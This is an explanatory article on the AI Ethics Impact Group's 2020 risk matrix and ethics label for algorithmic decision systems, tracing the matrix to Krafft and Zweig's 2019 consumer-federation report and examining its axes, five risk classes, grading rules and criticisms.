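# The AI Ethics Impact Group's risk matrix for classifying AI application contexts

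## The AI Ethics Label and why it needs a measure of context

The AI Ethics Impact Group is a German consortium of engineers, computer scientists and philosophers. In April 2020 it proposed a label that grades AI systems on ethical qualities, and a method for deciding how good the grades must be for a particular use. VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung led the group. VDE is an association of electrical engineers with about 36,000 members, which also represents Germany in several standards bodies. The Bertelsmann Stiftung is a foundation that works as a think tank and runs a project on the ethics of algorithms. The other members came from research institutes in Kaiserslautern, Darmstadt, Stuttgart, Tübingen and Karlsruhe, and from the Berlin think tank iRights.Lab. The group started work in October 2019, according to a notice from the University of Tübingen, where three of the seventeen authors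 worked.

It covers algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems, which are software that turns data about a person or thing into a score or category that informs or makes a decision. Examples include systems that produce credit scores or predict whether a convicted person will offend again. The group included both systems that learn from data and systems that follow rules written by hand.

By 2020 governments, companies and charities had published well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines, and nearly all named the same few values, such as privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) argued that this agreement was worth little as long as nobody could check whether a system lived up to those values. Companies willing to comply did not know what to build, watchdogs could not measure compliance, and legislators had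 nothing specific to enforce. The review *Putting AI ethics to work* dates the wave of high-level principles to 2016–2019 and describes a later turn "from what to how", towards audits, impact assessments and standards. The group used nearly the same phrase for its own work.

### From values to letters

The group uses the VCIO model to make values checkable. The model is named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. For example, transparency is a value. One criterion for it is that the developer discloses where the data came from, and an indicator for that criterion is whether anyone has documented the data's origin. The observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. Complete logging of all training and operating data, with version control, ranks highest, logging through an intermediary such as the data supplier ranks lower, and no logging ranks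 last. An inspector can find out which of these answers applies.

None of the levels follows logically from the one above it. People have to argue for each choice of criterion and indicator, and the group acknowledges that these choices are as normative as the choice of values. It uses an example from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, a co-author of the paper. People who drink from a lake and people who fish in it both care about water quality, but they want different phosphate levels, because a low level is better for drinking water than for the fish. Even if a chemist measures the phosphate exactly, the two parties will still disagree about what counts as a good result. The model helps people reach a point where they can negotiate such a disagreement, but does not settle it for them.

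The AI Ethics Label displays a letter grade for each of six values (transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability) but no overall grade. The group took the idea from the energy efficiency labels on household appliances. An A means that a system fulfils the value completely or almost completely. The scale has five to seven steps, so the lowest grade is E, F or G.

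The group combines indicators into one letter using minimum requirements, the method it attributes to water quality ratings, where too much phosphate lowers the rating whatever the salt level. It rejected averaging, which works like school marks, where a B in one mathematics test makes up for a D in another and the pupil ends with a C. Suppose a value has four indicators and a system earns three As and one D. Counting A as 1 and D as 4, the average is 1.75, which rounds to a B. Under minimum requirements, in their simplest form, the system gets a D.

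The argument for this strictness is that every indicator is a necessary condition. A developer who tests a system for bias, finds some and leaves it in place has achieved no more than a developer who never tested. The group acknowledges that a provider whose system is rated B gains nothing on the label by improving one indicator, and it suggests a plus sign as a reward. The group is also a little unclear about the rule. It states in the main text that indicators cannot offset one another, but a footnote allows for "compensation" between them and does not explain how the two fit together.

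Much of the label was unfinished. The group worked out indicators only for transparency, justice and accountability, called even those too rough for direct use, and described the other three values in prose. It left the parties concerned to negotiate the thresholds for each grade. Its "initial hypothesis" was that grades A to D would need an independent assessment, while a manufacturer could declare grades E to G itself.

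### One rating, many uses

A buyer or regulator cannot judge from the label's six letter ratings alone whether a system is acceptable for a given job. The group's example is software that estimates a convicted criminal's risk of reoffending. A court or parole board could use it to help decide whether to release someone, and the same software could help determine reintegration measures after release. The system's ratings are the same in both settings. The group considers this an advantage because assessors can rate a system before it is used and buyers can compare products by their ratings.

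The letter grades a system needs depend on how it is used. The group therefore added the risk matrix, a chart that places an application context (the use of a system and the social setting in which its decisions take effect) by how much harm it could do and how far the affected people depend on the decision. Its five classes range from contexts that need no rating to those in which no AI is permissible. For a class in between, a regulator might demand at least a B on every value. The group does not place either use of the relapse software on the matrix, but parole would probably rank higher, since a person's liberty depends on it.

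The group sorts uses into classes instead of writing requirements for each one. It compares the task to criminal law, where no legislature could list a prison sentence for every conceivable case. It also wanted companies with harmless products to learn quickly that they would face no requirements. The division also separates describing a system, which the label does, from deciding what is acceptable, which is left to regulators and users. In the group's words, "only both steps together" can determine whether a system is ethical in a given situation.

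### The consumer federation's report of 2019

The matrix predates the group and first appeared in Krafft and Zweig (2019), *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* ("Transparency and traceability of algorithm-based decision processes"), a report dated 22 January 2019 for the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), the federation of German consumer organisations. Krafft and Zweig examined how much disclosure and outside control different ADM systems need. They argued that monitoring every system would cost far more than it was worth and would hold back innovation, so the depth of regulation should follow the risk. They wrote about consumers and mainly about systems that learn from data, but they held that the scheme applies equally to workplaces, schools, universities and the welfare system. A few months later, vzbv set out its own position in *Algorithmenkontrolle*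 (2019), which has a chapter on a "risk check" for ADM systems.

The 2019 matrix is based on what Krafft and Zweig call socioinformatic analysis, which means examining software together with the people and institutions around it. Their best example is aircraft seating, where inspecting the algorithm alone would not reveal a safety risk. A passenger survey found that 35% of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra sat apart from their travelling companions, against an average of 18%. This is an annoyance for any one passenger, but a Royal Aeronautical Society study found that in an evacuation separated family members move towards each other, sometimes against the escape routes, and can slow everybody down.

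The analyst first identifies everyone who could suffer, cause, increase or reduce the harm, and then considers how their behaviour will change once the system is in use. For example, bank clerks may start deferring to the system's score, and applicants may learn to game it.

Krafft and Zweig also show that a change of audience alone can change the risk. Adults can click away from a video that YouTube's autoplay function has picked, but toddlers whose parents have left them in front of the screen cannot. The data, software and output are the same for both audiences, but a disturbing video could do far more harm to the toddlers. The group made the same point a year later with the example of the relapse software.

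People sometimes attribute the matrix to Katharina Zweig, who heads the Algorithm Accountability Lab at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern. That is right for the 2019 version, which she wrote with Tobias Krafft, but she did not co-write the group's 2020 report. Krafft and Marc Hauer, both members of her laboratory, helped write it, and the laboratory contributed chiefly the risk matrix. The chapter on the matrix credits Krafft and Zweig's earlier report for the scheme, its division into five classes and both of its diagrams.

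### Can anyone grade a system apart from its use?

The label is hard to reconcile with one of Krafft and Zweig's conclusions. They reject an "Algorithmen-TÜV", a general inspection body for algorithms modelled on the German TÜV associations that test cars and machinery. They argue that ADM systems, unlike other technical products, cannot be evaluated and approved apart from the social context in which they operate. They do support an agency with narrower tasks, which would mainly oversee transparency duties and carry out some of the checks. A year later, Krafft co-authored the proposal for a label that a system receives "independently from its future use".

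The two-step design answers the objection as far as approval is concerned. Unlike a TÜV sticker, which certifies that a car may go on the road, the label does not certify that a system may be used. Permission depends on the matrix, which is entirely about context, so a system with six As could still be banned from use in the highest class.

Krafft and Zweig, however, wrote "evaluated" as well as "approved", and a grade is an evaluation. The design does less well here because several of the indicators behind the letter grades depend on how the system is used. The table below lists a selection of indicators from the group's own worked examples, and the last column gives an assessment of how far a developer could answer each one before selling the system.

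| Value | Indicator | What the best answer requires | Answerable before use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Are the settings of the learning method accessible? | Access for everyone | Yes |
| Transparency | Is the data's origin documented? | Logs of training data and operating data | In part |
| Justice | Do simulations look for bias before implementation? | Simulations designed for the specific use | Only for a use already chosen |
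| Justice | Who has access to the application? | Unrestricted access | Seldom; the operator usually decides |
| Accountability | Are responsibilities settled in the operating institution? | A clearly defined contract | No |

A parole board using the relapse software may have a contract that specifies who answers for errors, while a reintegration service using it may have nothing in writing. By the group's own indicators, the two should get different accountability grades even though the software is identical. Simulations built around parole decisions would also not earn the best grade for justice once the software is used to plan support after release. The claim that the rating stays the same is therefore true of only some of what the label measures. The minimum rule makes this worse, because one weak answer from an operator can lower the grade for a whole value, whereas an average would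 dilute it.

From the start, the group wanted a rating that does not depend on context. It also held that the effects of an AI system depend on the organisation that runs it, so it included requirements for that organisation in the same rating. Both aims are reasonable, but a single letter fixed before the system is used cannot meet both.

A system's openness to inspection can also affect both its label and its risk class. It counts towards transparency on the label, and in the 2019 report it helps to decide the class. More than 4,000 volunteers had donated their Google search results to a 2017 study, which found little or no personalisation, and Krafft and Zweig rated the search engine's risk as fairly low partly because outsiders could keep checking this. Facebook's news feed allowed no comparable check, so they assumed the worst and placed it one class higher. An opaque system could therefore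 receive both a worse letter and a stricter class, and the AI Ethics Impact Group does not discuss whether it intends this.

Splitting the label between developers and operators would solve most of the problem. The group already distinguishes requirements for developers from those for organisations that use a system. The developer's grades could come with the product, and each operator could add its own at deployment. Buyers could no longer filter a catalogue by one finished set of letter grades, a convenience that was a large part of the label's appeal.

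VDE kept to the single description. In April 2022 it published *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022), a specification built on the same model. The specification covers "socio-technical characteristics" of products and can serve as the basis for a trust label. Consumers, companies and public bodies can use the description to define their requirements. A year later, Sebastian Hallensleben, who had led the group's project, presented it as an "AI Trust Standard & Label" in *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023).

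## The two axes: intensity of potential harm and dependence on the decision

The horizontal axis of the risk matrix shows how badly the use of an ADM system could harm people, organisations or society. The AI Ethics Impact Group asks three questions to place a use on it:

- Does the use damage the fundamental rights of people or companies, equality or social justice? The damage could be a threat to pensions or health insurance for large parts of the population. At worst it means deaths, for example if a system influences the treatment of intensive care patients.
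- How many people does it affect? The group's example is the assessment of job applicants.
- Could it affect society as a whole, even if nobody can point to any direct damage? The example here is a personalised selection of political news.

The group gives no rule for combining the answers. An assessor has to decide, for example, whether a use that might endanger a few lives belongs further to the right than one that might slightly disadvantage millions of people.

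In 2019, Krafft and Zweig had described the total harm more specifically, as a sum of two parts, which can be written as H = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) + S. Each h is the damage to one person, and S is possible further damage to society, which they call "superlinear" because it grows faster than the number of people affected. They also counted changes in behaviour as a possible harm, for instance when a system discourages people from taking part in something.

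### The umbrella and the nuclear accident

For the harm axis, the AI Ethics Impact Group rejects the common method of calculating risk by multiplying damage by its probability. It argues that this would equate leaving the house without an umbrella before a storm (likely, but trivial) with a nuclear accident (unlikely, but enormous). It adds that very large damage can create unacceptable "macro risks" that threaten our ability to act at all.

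The comparison does not work as stated, because multiplying cost by probability equates two risks only if the products are equal. Suppose a soaking costs €10 and has a 90% chance of happening, while a reactor accident costs €100 billion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year. The products are €9 and €1 million. They would be equal only if the yearly chance of an accident were about 1 in 11 billion.

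The argument for ignoring probability is stronger when the reactor is compared with many people who forget their umbrellas. On the same invented figures, about 111,000 soaked pedestrians add up to the same expected damage as the reactor does in a year, but hardly anyone would want to regulate the two alike, because people dry off and a country may not recover from a reactor accident. This is a good reason to give very large damage extra weight, but not to ignore probability, since a regulator can weight the damage first and then multiply it by the probability. A regulator who ignores probability altogether cannot distinguish a reactor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident from one with a 1 in 10 million chance.

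A better reason for leaving probability out is that nobody knows it for a new ADM system. The group did not give this reason, but Krafft and Zweig gave it later in 2020, when they revised the vertical axis.

### Control, switchability and redress

The vertical axis shows how little affected people can do to avoid, replace or correct the system's decision. The AI Ethics Impact Group names three factors that determine this.

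Control means that a person filters the output before it takes effect. An online shopper decides whether to buy a recommended item, so control is high. In the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power station, the machine acts without a person filtering its output, so control is low.

Switchability is the option to change to another system or avoid the decision altogether. Monopolies reduce it, and the group counts government bodies as monopolies. In the worst case, people cannot opt out without suffering socially. The group gives health care and the financial market as examples.

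Redress covers whether people can challenge or correct a decision and how long that takes. The group also counts compensation and liability under this factor.

A use can also move along this axis when the market around it changes. Krafft and Zweig discuss telematics contracts, in which a car insurer monitors how customers drive and sets the premium accordingly. In January 2019 customers could still choose an ordinary contract or another insurer. Krafft and Zweig warned that if customers lost these options, the assessment would change drastically and might justify a ban.

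### From second opinions to agency loss

The vertical axis has had three names in less than two years. In 2019 Krafft and Zweig called it the possibility of re-evaluation, meaning the chance of a second assessment after a wrong one. Ideally, providers with similar offers would each use a different ADM system, so that a consumer misjudged by one system could go to another provider. Shop recommendations come close, because almost every online shop makes its own. A human reviewer could also provide the second assessment, and should do so in important cases.

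The AI Ethics Impact Group's "dependence" axis kept both routes to re-evaluation, as switchability and redress, and added control. This made the axis broader than re-evaluation, which concerns what people can do after a mistake. Control and the option to avoid the system can also prevent the harm.

The third version appeared in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* by Krafft, Zweig and König, published online in October 2020 and in print in 2022. They named the axis "scope for agency loss", an idea from principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. A principal, such as a client, relies on an agent, such as a lawyer, who knows more and may have other interests. Agency loss is the difference between what the agent does and what it would do if it met the principal's legitimate expectations.

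In this version, the principals are the people a system assesses, and the agent is the system together with those who commission, design and run it. The relationship does not require a contract. A job applicant has not asked for the recruiting software and cannot demand a favourable result, but can legitimately expect it not to discriminate by gender or ethnicity. Agency loss is the harm that a better or more faithful system would have avoided. A wrong decision alone does not amount to agency loss, since human decision-makers also make wrong decisions.

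| Version | Vertical axis | What moves a use towards the risky end |
|---|---|---|
| Krafft and Zweig, 2019 | Possibility of re-evaluation | No other provider with a different system; no appeal to a human |
| AI Ethics Impact Group, April 2020 | Dependence on the decision | No human filter; no way to switch or opt out; no way to challenge the decision |
| Krafft and colleagues, October 2020 | Scope for agency loss | Little real choice; users cannot judge the system from its output; complex software that may learn unforeseen rules; full automation |

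The revised list of four factors drops appeals, which mattered in both earlier versions, and adds complexity. Complexity is a property of the software, and the group had tried to keep such properties on the label and out of the matrix.

### Is dependence a kind of probability?

Krafft and colleagues start from the usual definition of risk as an adverse event and its probability, but replace probability with the scope for agency loss. They prefer "scope" because the probabilities are often not exactly known. They add that this uncertainty can itself justify stricter regulation.

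Their reading partly fits the umbrella argument. The group objects to multiplying harm by probability on the harm axis, and a separate axis for likelihood leaves the harm value unchanged. The forgotten umbrella and the nuclear accident would therefore be far apart on the chart.

Assigning a risk class to a position on the matrix creates a problem. Krafft and colleagues hold that a reduction on either axis makes lighter regulation more suitable. The group agrees at least in part, since it would let a developer move a use out of the forbidden class by reducing dependence alone. A very harmful use can therefore qualify for lighter rules because dependence on the decision is low, much as multiplying a large loss by a small probability gives a smaller expected loss. But if some macro risks are unacceptable in themselves, as the group also holds, low dependence should not make up for them.

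The scope for switching providers is also only a rough guide to how often harm occurs. A tax office may get nearly every assessment right despite its monopoly, and credit scores may often be wrong even in a market with dozens of lenders. Competition pushes providers to improve only if customers notice poor results, which is presumably why Krafft and colleagues ask whether people can judge a system from its output. Redress is the hardest factor to interpret as a measure of probability, because an appeal usually comes after the mistake and mainly shortens or repairs the harm.

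### Five cases from the 2019 report

Krafft and Zweig discussed several uses that are harder to place than shop recommendations.

Krafft and Zweig want permanent monitoring of airline seating software because separated families could slow an evacuation. Evacuations are rare, but if probability does not count, the possible deaths put the software far to the right on the harm axis, towards medical systems. Its position on the dependence axis varies with whose situation one considers. A family can pay for adjacent seats or fly with another airline, but the passengers stuck behind that family in the aisle have no such option.

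A wrong credit score can do existential harm to someone who always repays debts but now cannot build a house. Errors in either direction also harm society. If scores are too generous, banks will eventually stop lending, and if they are too strict, people miss economic opportunities. Credit scoring therefore rates high on both parts of the 2019 sum, harm to individuals and harm to society.

In September 2018 the European Parliament voted to make most internet platforms liable for their users' copyright infringements. Krafft and Zweig expected this to force platforms to use upload filters, which check every comment and picture automatically. A user whose comment is blocked loses little. But such filters make many mistakes, and companies that fear penalties will block doubtful content, so open debate on the internet could be censored. Nearly all of the harm falls under the formula's S term,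 and an assessor who only added up individual complaints would miss it.

Some German states already checked annual income tax adjustments automatically. Taxpayers cannot choose another tax office, but anyone who objects can have a human official review the case. Krafft and Zweig conclude that this right to object lessens the effect of the monopoly. Tax assessment is harder to place in the 2020 version because it does badly on switchability and well on redress. That version has no equivalent of the label's minimum rule, so tax assessment belongs near the high end if the worst factor decides, and much lower if one good safeguard is enough.

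As Krafft and Zweig understood the plans in January 2019, China's citizen score would combine data on each citizen's debts, social contacts, offences and movements. A low score could bar people from foreign travel or certain jobs. They placed the system in the bottom right, high-risk corner of their chart because the harm was enormous and no second assessment was possible. They conceded that it would belong much further left from the Chinese point of view, since the government would see a large social benefit that outweighed the damage. But harm can be outweighed by benefits and still be large. If assessors may subtract benefits, the horizontal axis no longer shows potential harm, and anyone who thinks highly enough of a project can move it to the left.

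### Overlapping axes and missing scales

The AI Ethics Impact Group acknowledges that the two axes correlate and that this makes any dividing line between the classes somewhat vague. For example, a provider that dominates its market affects many people, which counts as harm, and leaves them few alternatives, which counts as dependence, so its dominance moves the use along both axes. The group also notes that serious harm takes longer to put right, which ties redress to severity. In the telematics case, Krafft and Zweig describe the loss of alternative contracts as a change in the potential harm, although it clearly belongs on the dependence axis.

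Neither axis has units or cut-off points, only a "low" end and a "high" end. Krafft and colleagues argue that a risk matrix should give an overview and cannot replace a detailed assessment of each case, and that rigid boundaries would be inappropriate because societies differ in how much risk they tolerate. That is a fair defence of a teaching aid, but the AI Ethics Impact Group wanted a classification "sufficiently precise" to give companies legal certainty. An unmarked chart does not give that certainty to a company whose product lies somewhere in the middle.

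The wording is also careless in places. The group describes dependence, the vertical axis, as "vulnerability" in its text, but both of its diagrams print "vulnerability" beside the horizontal axis. A margin note also links vulnerability to the horizontal axis and calls dependence "exposure". The group also writes that the easier it is to avoid the harm, the "further left on the y-axis" a system lands, presumably meaning the low end, since the y-axis is vertical. These slips are easy to correct, but "vulnerability" could mislead an assessor deciding which axis should account for the special weakness of, say, small children.

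### Workshops, and whether people agree

Krafft and Zweig knew that people would place the same use differently on the matrix, so they proposed workshops where all the important parties would place a system together and explain their reasons. This process should leave them largely in agreement. The AI Ethics Impact Group also calls for broad participation, but leaves the final classification to regulators. Krafft and Zweig's proposal does not settle who chooses the participants or what happens if they fail to agree. The citizen score shows how much the choice of participants could matter.

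Nobody seems to have published a test of whether different people or workshops put the same use in the same place on this matrix. Agreement was only moderate on a similar task in *ExploreGen* (2024), where three annotators judged the risk classes that a language model had assigned to uses of AI under the EU AI Act. Their Fleiss' kappa was 49.1%, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement. For example, the model rated robots that detect obstacles and people as limited or low risk, but two annotators wanted a high rating because a malfunction could seriously injure someone. The kappa may overstate agreement, because the annotators saw the model's answers and may simply have accepted some of them.

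People can still struggle to classify AI systems when they have written definitions. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a large industrial company use an online tool to classify AI systems under the same law. They observed the participants' difficulties but did not measure agreement. Participants struggled with terms such as "safety component", and several considered how somebody might misuse a system when the question was about its intended purpose. Of the 67 who worked without an observer, 21 reported difficulties with particular questions. Participants could consult legal definitions and examples, whereas an assessor using the group's matrix has only three questions and three factors.

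Experts can also disagree when they assess risks. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, ten accident investigators rated the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of 12 real aviation events, and their agreement was low to moderate. *LITMUS* (2026), which describes a tool for documenting the risks of AI uses, cites earlier findings of low agreement about future harms and attributes this disagreement to the assessors' subjectivity and social position.

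The most awkward finding for the workshop idea comes from *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013), which studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings stayed widely scattered even after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt trace the differences to worldviews and beliefs that people seldom state openly. A workshop might usefully bring such beliefs into the open, but it might also produce a compromise that a second workshop with other participants would not repeat.

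### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Risk matrices are much older than AI regulation, and the best-known criticism of them is mathematical. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix combining frequency and severity can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or even rate the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this last error risk inversion and illustrates it with Cox's example of environmental damage from leaking fuel.

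Inversion can arise in a matrix that counts any probability above 10% and any damage above €1 million as high. A hazard with an 11% chance of causing €1.1 million of damage is high on both axes, and its expected damage is €121,000. A hazard with a 9% chance of causing €50 million of damage is high only on the damage axis, so it ranks lower, although its expected damage is €4.5 million, about 37 times as much.

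The AI Ethics Impact Group can partly answer the inversion objection, which assumes that a risk has a true size, namely probability times damage. The group denies that this product is the right measure. The objection applies more strongly to Krafft, Zweig and König, who treat their vertical axis as a stand-in for likelihood. Cox warns that a matrix can be worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the most severe hazards are also the rarest. A similar correlation could easily arise with ADM systems, since a hospital will probably have a doctor check a diagnosis if an error could kill, whereas nobody checks each advertisement for shoes.

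Cox's other objection, which applies to every version of the matrix, is that assessors have to interpret the categories subjectively, and two assessors may give the same risk opposite ratings. He recommends using such matrices cautiously, and only with a careful explanation of the judgments in them. Krafft and Zweig's workshops would at least produce that explanation.

### The Weizenbaum Institute's alternative

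Müller, Schüßler and Kirchner proposed a matrix with different axes. They discussed a new legal framework for algorithmic decision systems in *Die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* ("The regulation of artificial intelligence", 2020), and the Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* (2021) presents their matrix. It replaces severity and probability with system-related and application-related risk. System-related risk comes from the algorithm, the model or the training data, and is higher if the results are biased, if people cannot understand them, or if the system keeps learning during use. Application-related risk comes from the field where the system is used.

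A dating app is in the green area because its users have joined voluntarily and need not fear physical or financial damage, even though the app may be impossible to interpret and so carry a high system-related risk. COMPAS, which American judges have used to estimate whether suspected offenders will commit further crimes, is in the red area. It affects people's liberty, they cannot escape it because the state applies it, and researchers found that it overestimated the risk for people of colour.

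In the Weizenbaum matrix, application-related risk covers most of what the AI Ethics Impact Group divides between two axes, including both how severe the harm is and whether people can avoid the decision. System-related risk covers matters that the group assigns to the label, such as transparency and bias. The Weizenbaum matrix therefore puts the system and its context on one chart, but does not distinguish harmful decisions that people can avoid from those they cannot.

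In return, it can show the effect of improving the software. Another group of researchers used fewer parameters than COMPAS's 137 and obtained results that were less distorted and easier to understand. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, this strategy could in theory move COMPAS from red to yellow. On the AI Ethics Impact Group's matrix, the same improvement might earn the software better letters for justice and transparency, but its use in court would keep the same position, because the defendant would be just as dependent on the decision and have just as much to lose.

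## The five risk classes and what each requires

Krafft and Zweig, who devised the risk matrix's five classes, found that this number had held up so far in several years of discussing ADM systems with experts, and they wanted workshops to check whether it would continue to. The AI Ethics Impact Group is less committed to five. It argues for at least three classes between the two extremes, and its advice to policymakers mentions "4 or 5 levels".

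In the 2019 report, the duties accumulate, so an operator in class 3 must also do everything that classes 1 and 2 require. The group says that requirements increase but does not repeat this rule. The table lists the 2019 duties, with examples from that report and from Krafft and colleagues' October 2020 paper.

| Class | Threshold | Duties added at this level | Example, 2019 | Example, October 2020 |
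|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Very little harm or dependence | None, unless somebody suspects harm | Clothing adverts | Clothes sent to suit a customer's taste |
| 1 | Risk high enough to need outside checks | State the quality measure and learning method; describe the system's role in the decision; offer a test interface | Web search | Adverts in a search engine |
| 2 | Errors can do serious harm and are hard to correct | Name the training and input data; let inspectors recalculate the quality figures | Job adverts | Selection of job applicants |
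| 3 | Risk exceeds a limit set by society | Hand over the training data; open up the learning process; use only explainable methods | Election adverts | Breast cancer diagnosis |
| 4 | Risk too high to accept | No learning ADM system | None | Autonomous weapons, as a disputed case |

### From clothing adverts to election adverts

All four 2019 examples can run on the same recommendation algorithm. They differ in what the system recommends, the data it learns from and the harm a bad recommendation can do.

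A poor suggestion for a dress does almost no harm, so clothing adverts belong in class 0. Krafft and Zweig see no general need for operators to register class 0 systems with a supervisory body, although the German Informatics Society had demanded this for every ADM system. If somebody suspects that a shop advertises more expensive clothes to one group of customers, investigators can compare the average prices shown to each group and test whether the difference is more than chance. If it is, the shop's system may move up to class 1. The investigators would have to collect the adverts from outside, because a class 0 operator does not have to offer them an interface. The group expects most AI systems to fall into class 0.

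As a rule of thumb, Class 1 begins where a system takes part in a social decision subject to legal requirements. The operator must allow black-box analysis, in which testers vary the input and compare the results without seeing the code. The operator must also name the quality measure the system is built to maximise. More than 20 such measures exist, and the choice shows what the operator is aiming for.

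Krafft and Zweig checked how far Google's search engine already met these duties. Google had published a guide of more than 150 pages on how its human raters judge search results, which is more than class 1 requires. But it kept the resulting scores secret, disclosed hardly anything about its learning method and offered researchers no interface. The AI Ethics Impact Group asks for less in class 1. Its recommendation covers the interface and the description of the system's role, but not the quality measure or the learning method.

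Job adverts are in class 2 because the system might, for example, show certain vacancies only to young people, which may be unlawful age discrimination. Inspectors need to know which characteristics the system uses and where the data come from so that they can look for age, gender and proxies for either. Somebody's orders from a chemist's shop, for instance, can reveal their gender. Krafft and Zweig found that the recruitment site Stepstone had published neither its data sources nor its quality measure.

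The wording of class 2 changed in 2020. Under the 2019 report, class 2 operators only have to describe the data, and inspectors receive the data themselves in class 3. The AI Ethics Impact Group wants class 2 input data "fully disclosed" to an audience chosen by the regulator, which could mean that operators already have to hand over the data in class 2.

For class 3, Krafft and Zweig start from German broadcasting law, which gives access to airtime for election adverts to every party with at least one approved regional list. They want the same principle to apply online. An algorithm that chooses which voters see which adverts could favour some parties and neglect others, even if nobody intended it. The operator must therefore give inspectors the training data and either the program code or the settings needed to repeat the training.

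Code alone may not help much. In 2017 France published its tax calculation software, which had over 17,000 variables and about 1,000 functions. The authorities had written it in their own language, "m", and did not release a compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program. Researchers could not run the software until hackathon participants built a compiler.

The group's threshold for class 3 is too broad. A use qualifies if any one of three conditions is met: the possible damage is very high, the people affected do not know about the system, or the system can work against their expectations. Read literally, this rule would move clothing adverts from class 0 to class 3 whenever shoppers do not realise that an algorithm chose them. Krafft and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring both severe harm and notable scope for the system to diverge from people's legitimate expectations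 without their knowledge.

### Access to medicines and medical diagnosis

The AI Ethics Impact Group's diagram includes a fifth use of the recommendation algorithm, personalised access to medicines or therapies, but the text does not assign it to a class. Since there are five uses and five classes, a reader could easily conclude that it belongs in class 4. Krafft and Zweig lend some support to this reading when they suggest that society might do without learning systems for personalised adverts for medical services, because these could steer vulnerable people towards untested treatments.

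Krafft and colleagues put medical diagnosis in class 3, using breast cancer detection in scans as their example. If the system misses a tumour, the patient may die, and if it raises a false alarm, she may lose a healthy breast. Such systems find a larger share of real cancers than human experts do, but also raise many more false alarms. Experts therefore check the positive results, which are far fewer than the total number of scans. This catches false alarms but not missed tumours, since nobody has to recheck a scan the system has cleared.

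If access to medicines does belong one class higher than diagnosis, patients' dependence on the decision explains the difference better than the severity of the harm, because mistakes in either can kill. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask another doctor, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a drug may have no other way to get it.

### How missing information raises a class

Krafft and Zweig apply their worst-case rule for opaque systems to the "filter bubble", a term the internet activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011. Pariser feared that algorithms would show people only political news that matched their views, until different groups ended up with different facts. A filter bubble requires, among other things, a high degree of personalisation.

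Krafft and Zweig put Google's search engine in class 1 because a 2017 study had found too little personalisation to create filter bubbles. AlgorithmWatch and Zweig's laboratory ran that study on donated Google results before the German federal election. Users' ability to switch to Bing or Yahoo also supported the classification, although the market was small. The classification covers only the risk of filter bubbles, and applies only as long as tests keep finding little personalisation.

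Facebook's news feed went into class 2 because technical obstacles and data protection made a similar study almost impossible. The worst-case rule puts little burden on a clothing shop because even the worst case there is mild.

This gives companies a reason to open their systems to inspection, and Krafft and Zweig advise them to meet as many of the duties as possible voluntarily. It also means that a system's class can change. Because duties accumulate, Facebook would have to offer the test interface required in class 1 for its class 2 news feed. If tests then showed a balanced selection of news, the reason for placing the feed in class 2 would disappear, and it could drop to class 1.

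Krafft and colleagues give a different reason for the same class. They assign class 2 to social networks that filter information for millions of people, because the filtering can damage public debate and the democratic process. By this reasoning, the news feed would stay in class 2 no matter how open Facebook became. This view is more convincing because a feed that is balanced today can still do great damage if the company changes its settings.

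### From a class to letter grades

The AI Ethics Label applies once a use has a class. The AI Ethics Impact Group gives one example, in which a class 2 system could need at least a B in every rating. It sets no grades for classes 1 and 3. Regulators would decide the required grades and the class of each kind of use, and the group strongly recommends that scientists accompany the process.

In this invented example, a company wants to use a tool that ranks job applicants, and the regulator has put this use in class 2 with the "at least B" rule. The table shows the tool's grades as first offered, after the vendor improves its tests for bias, and after the vendor moves the improved tool to a data centre that wastes energy.

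| Value | First version | Better bias tests | Wasteful data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | B | B | B |
| Accountability | B | B | B |
| Privacy | A | A | A |
| Justice | **C** | B | B |
| Reliability | A | A | A |
| Environmental sustainability | B | B | **C** |
| Result | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The first version fails because of one low grade, despite its As for privacy and reliability. That seems right for a tool that may treat applicants unfairly. Failing the third version seems less sensible, because it treats applicants exactly as the second does. A regulator could avoid this by setting different minimum grades for different values, which the group allows. For hiring, the minimums might be an A for justice and a D for environmental sustainability.

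The class would also affect who assigns the grades. The group would let vendors declare only grades below D themselves, so no vendor could qualify for class 2 through self-declaration alone. Self-declared grades would be useful only where a regulator accepts grades below D.

The group does not explain how the grades relate to each class's duties. For example, the hiring tool might earn a B for transparency even though its operator refuses to let inspectors recalculate the quality figures. A regulator would need to know whether the B is enough or whether the operator must also prove that it has met each duty.

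### VDE's specification leaves the classes out

VDE SPEC 90012, the VCIO specification that VDE published in April 2022, has neither the five risk classes nor any minimum grades. Its description of a product is "independent of the risk posed by the product". The "trust classes" in one of its chapters are the letter grades from A to G, not risk classes. Hallensleben said in 2023 that which levels are acceptable for a given use is "a political decision, taken differently in every jurisdiction".

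VDE brought back the averaging that the group had rejected, so a regulator who applied the "at least B" rule to this later label would require less than the group intended. The specification scores an A as 0, a B as 1 and so on down to a G as 6. It averages the indicators to grade each criterion, then averages the criteria to grade the value, rounding each time. Three As and one D on a criterion's ordinary indicators therefore produce a B, whereas a strict minimum rule would produce a D.

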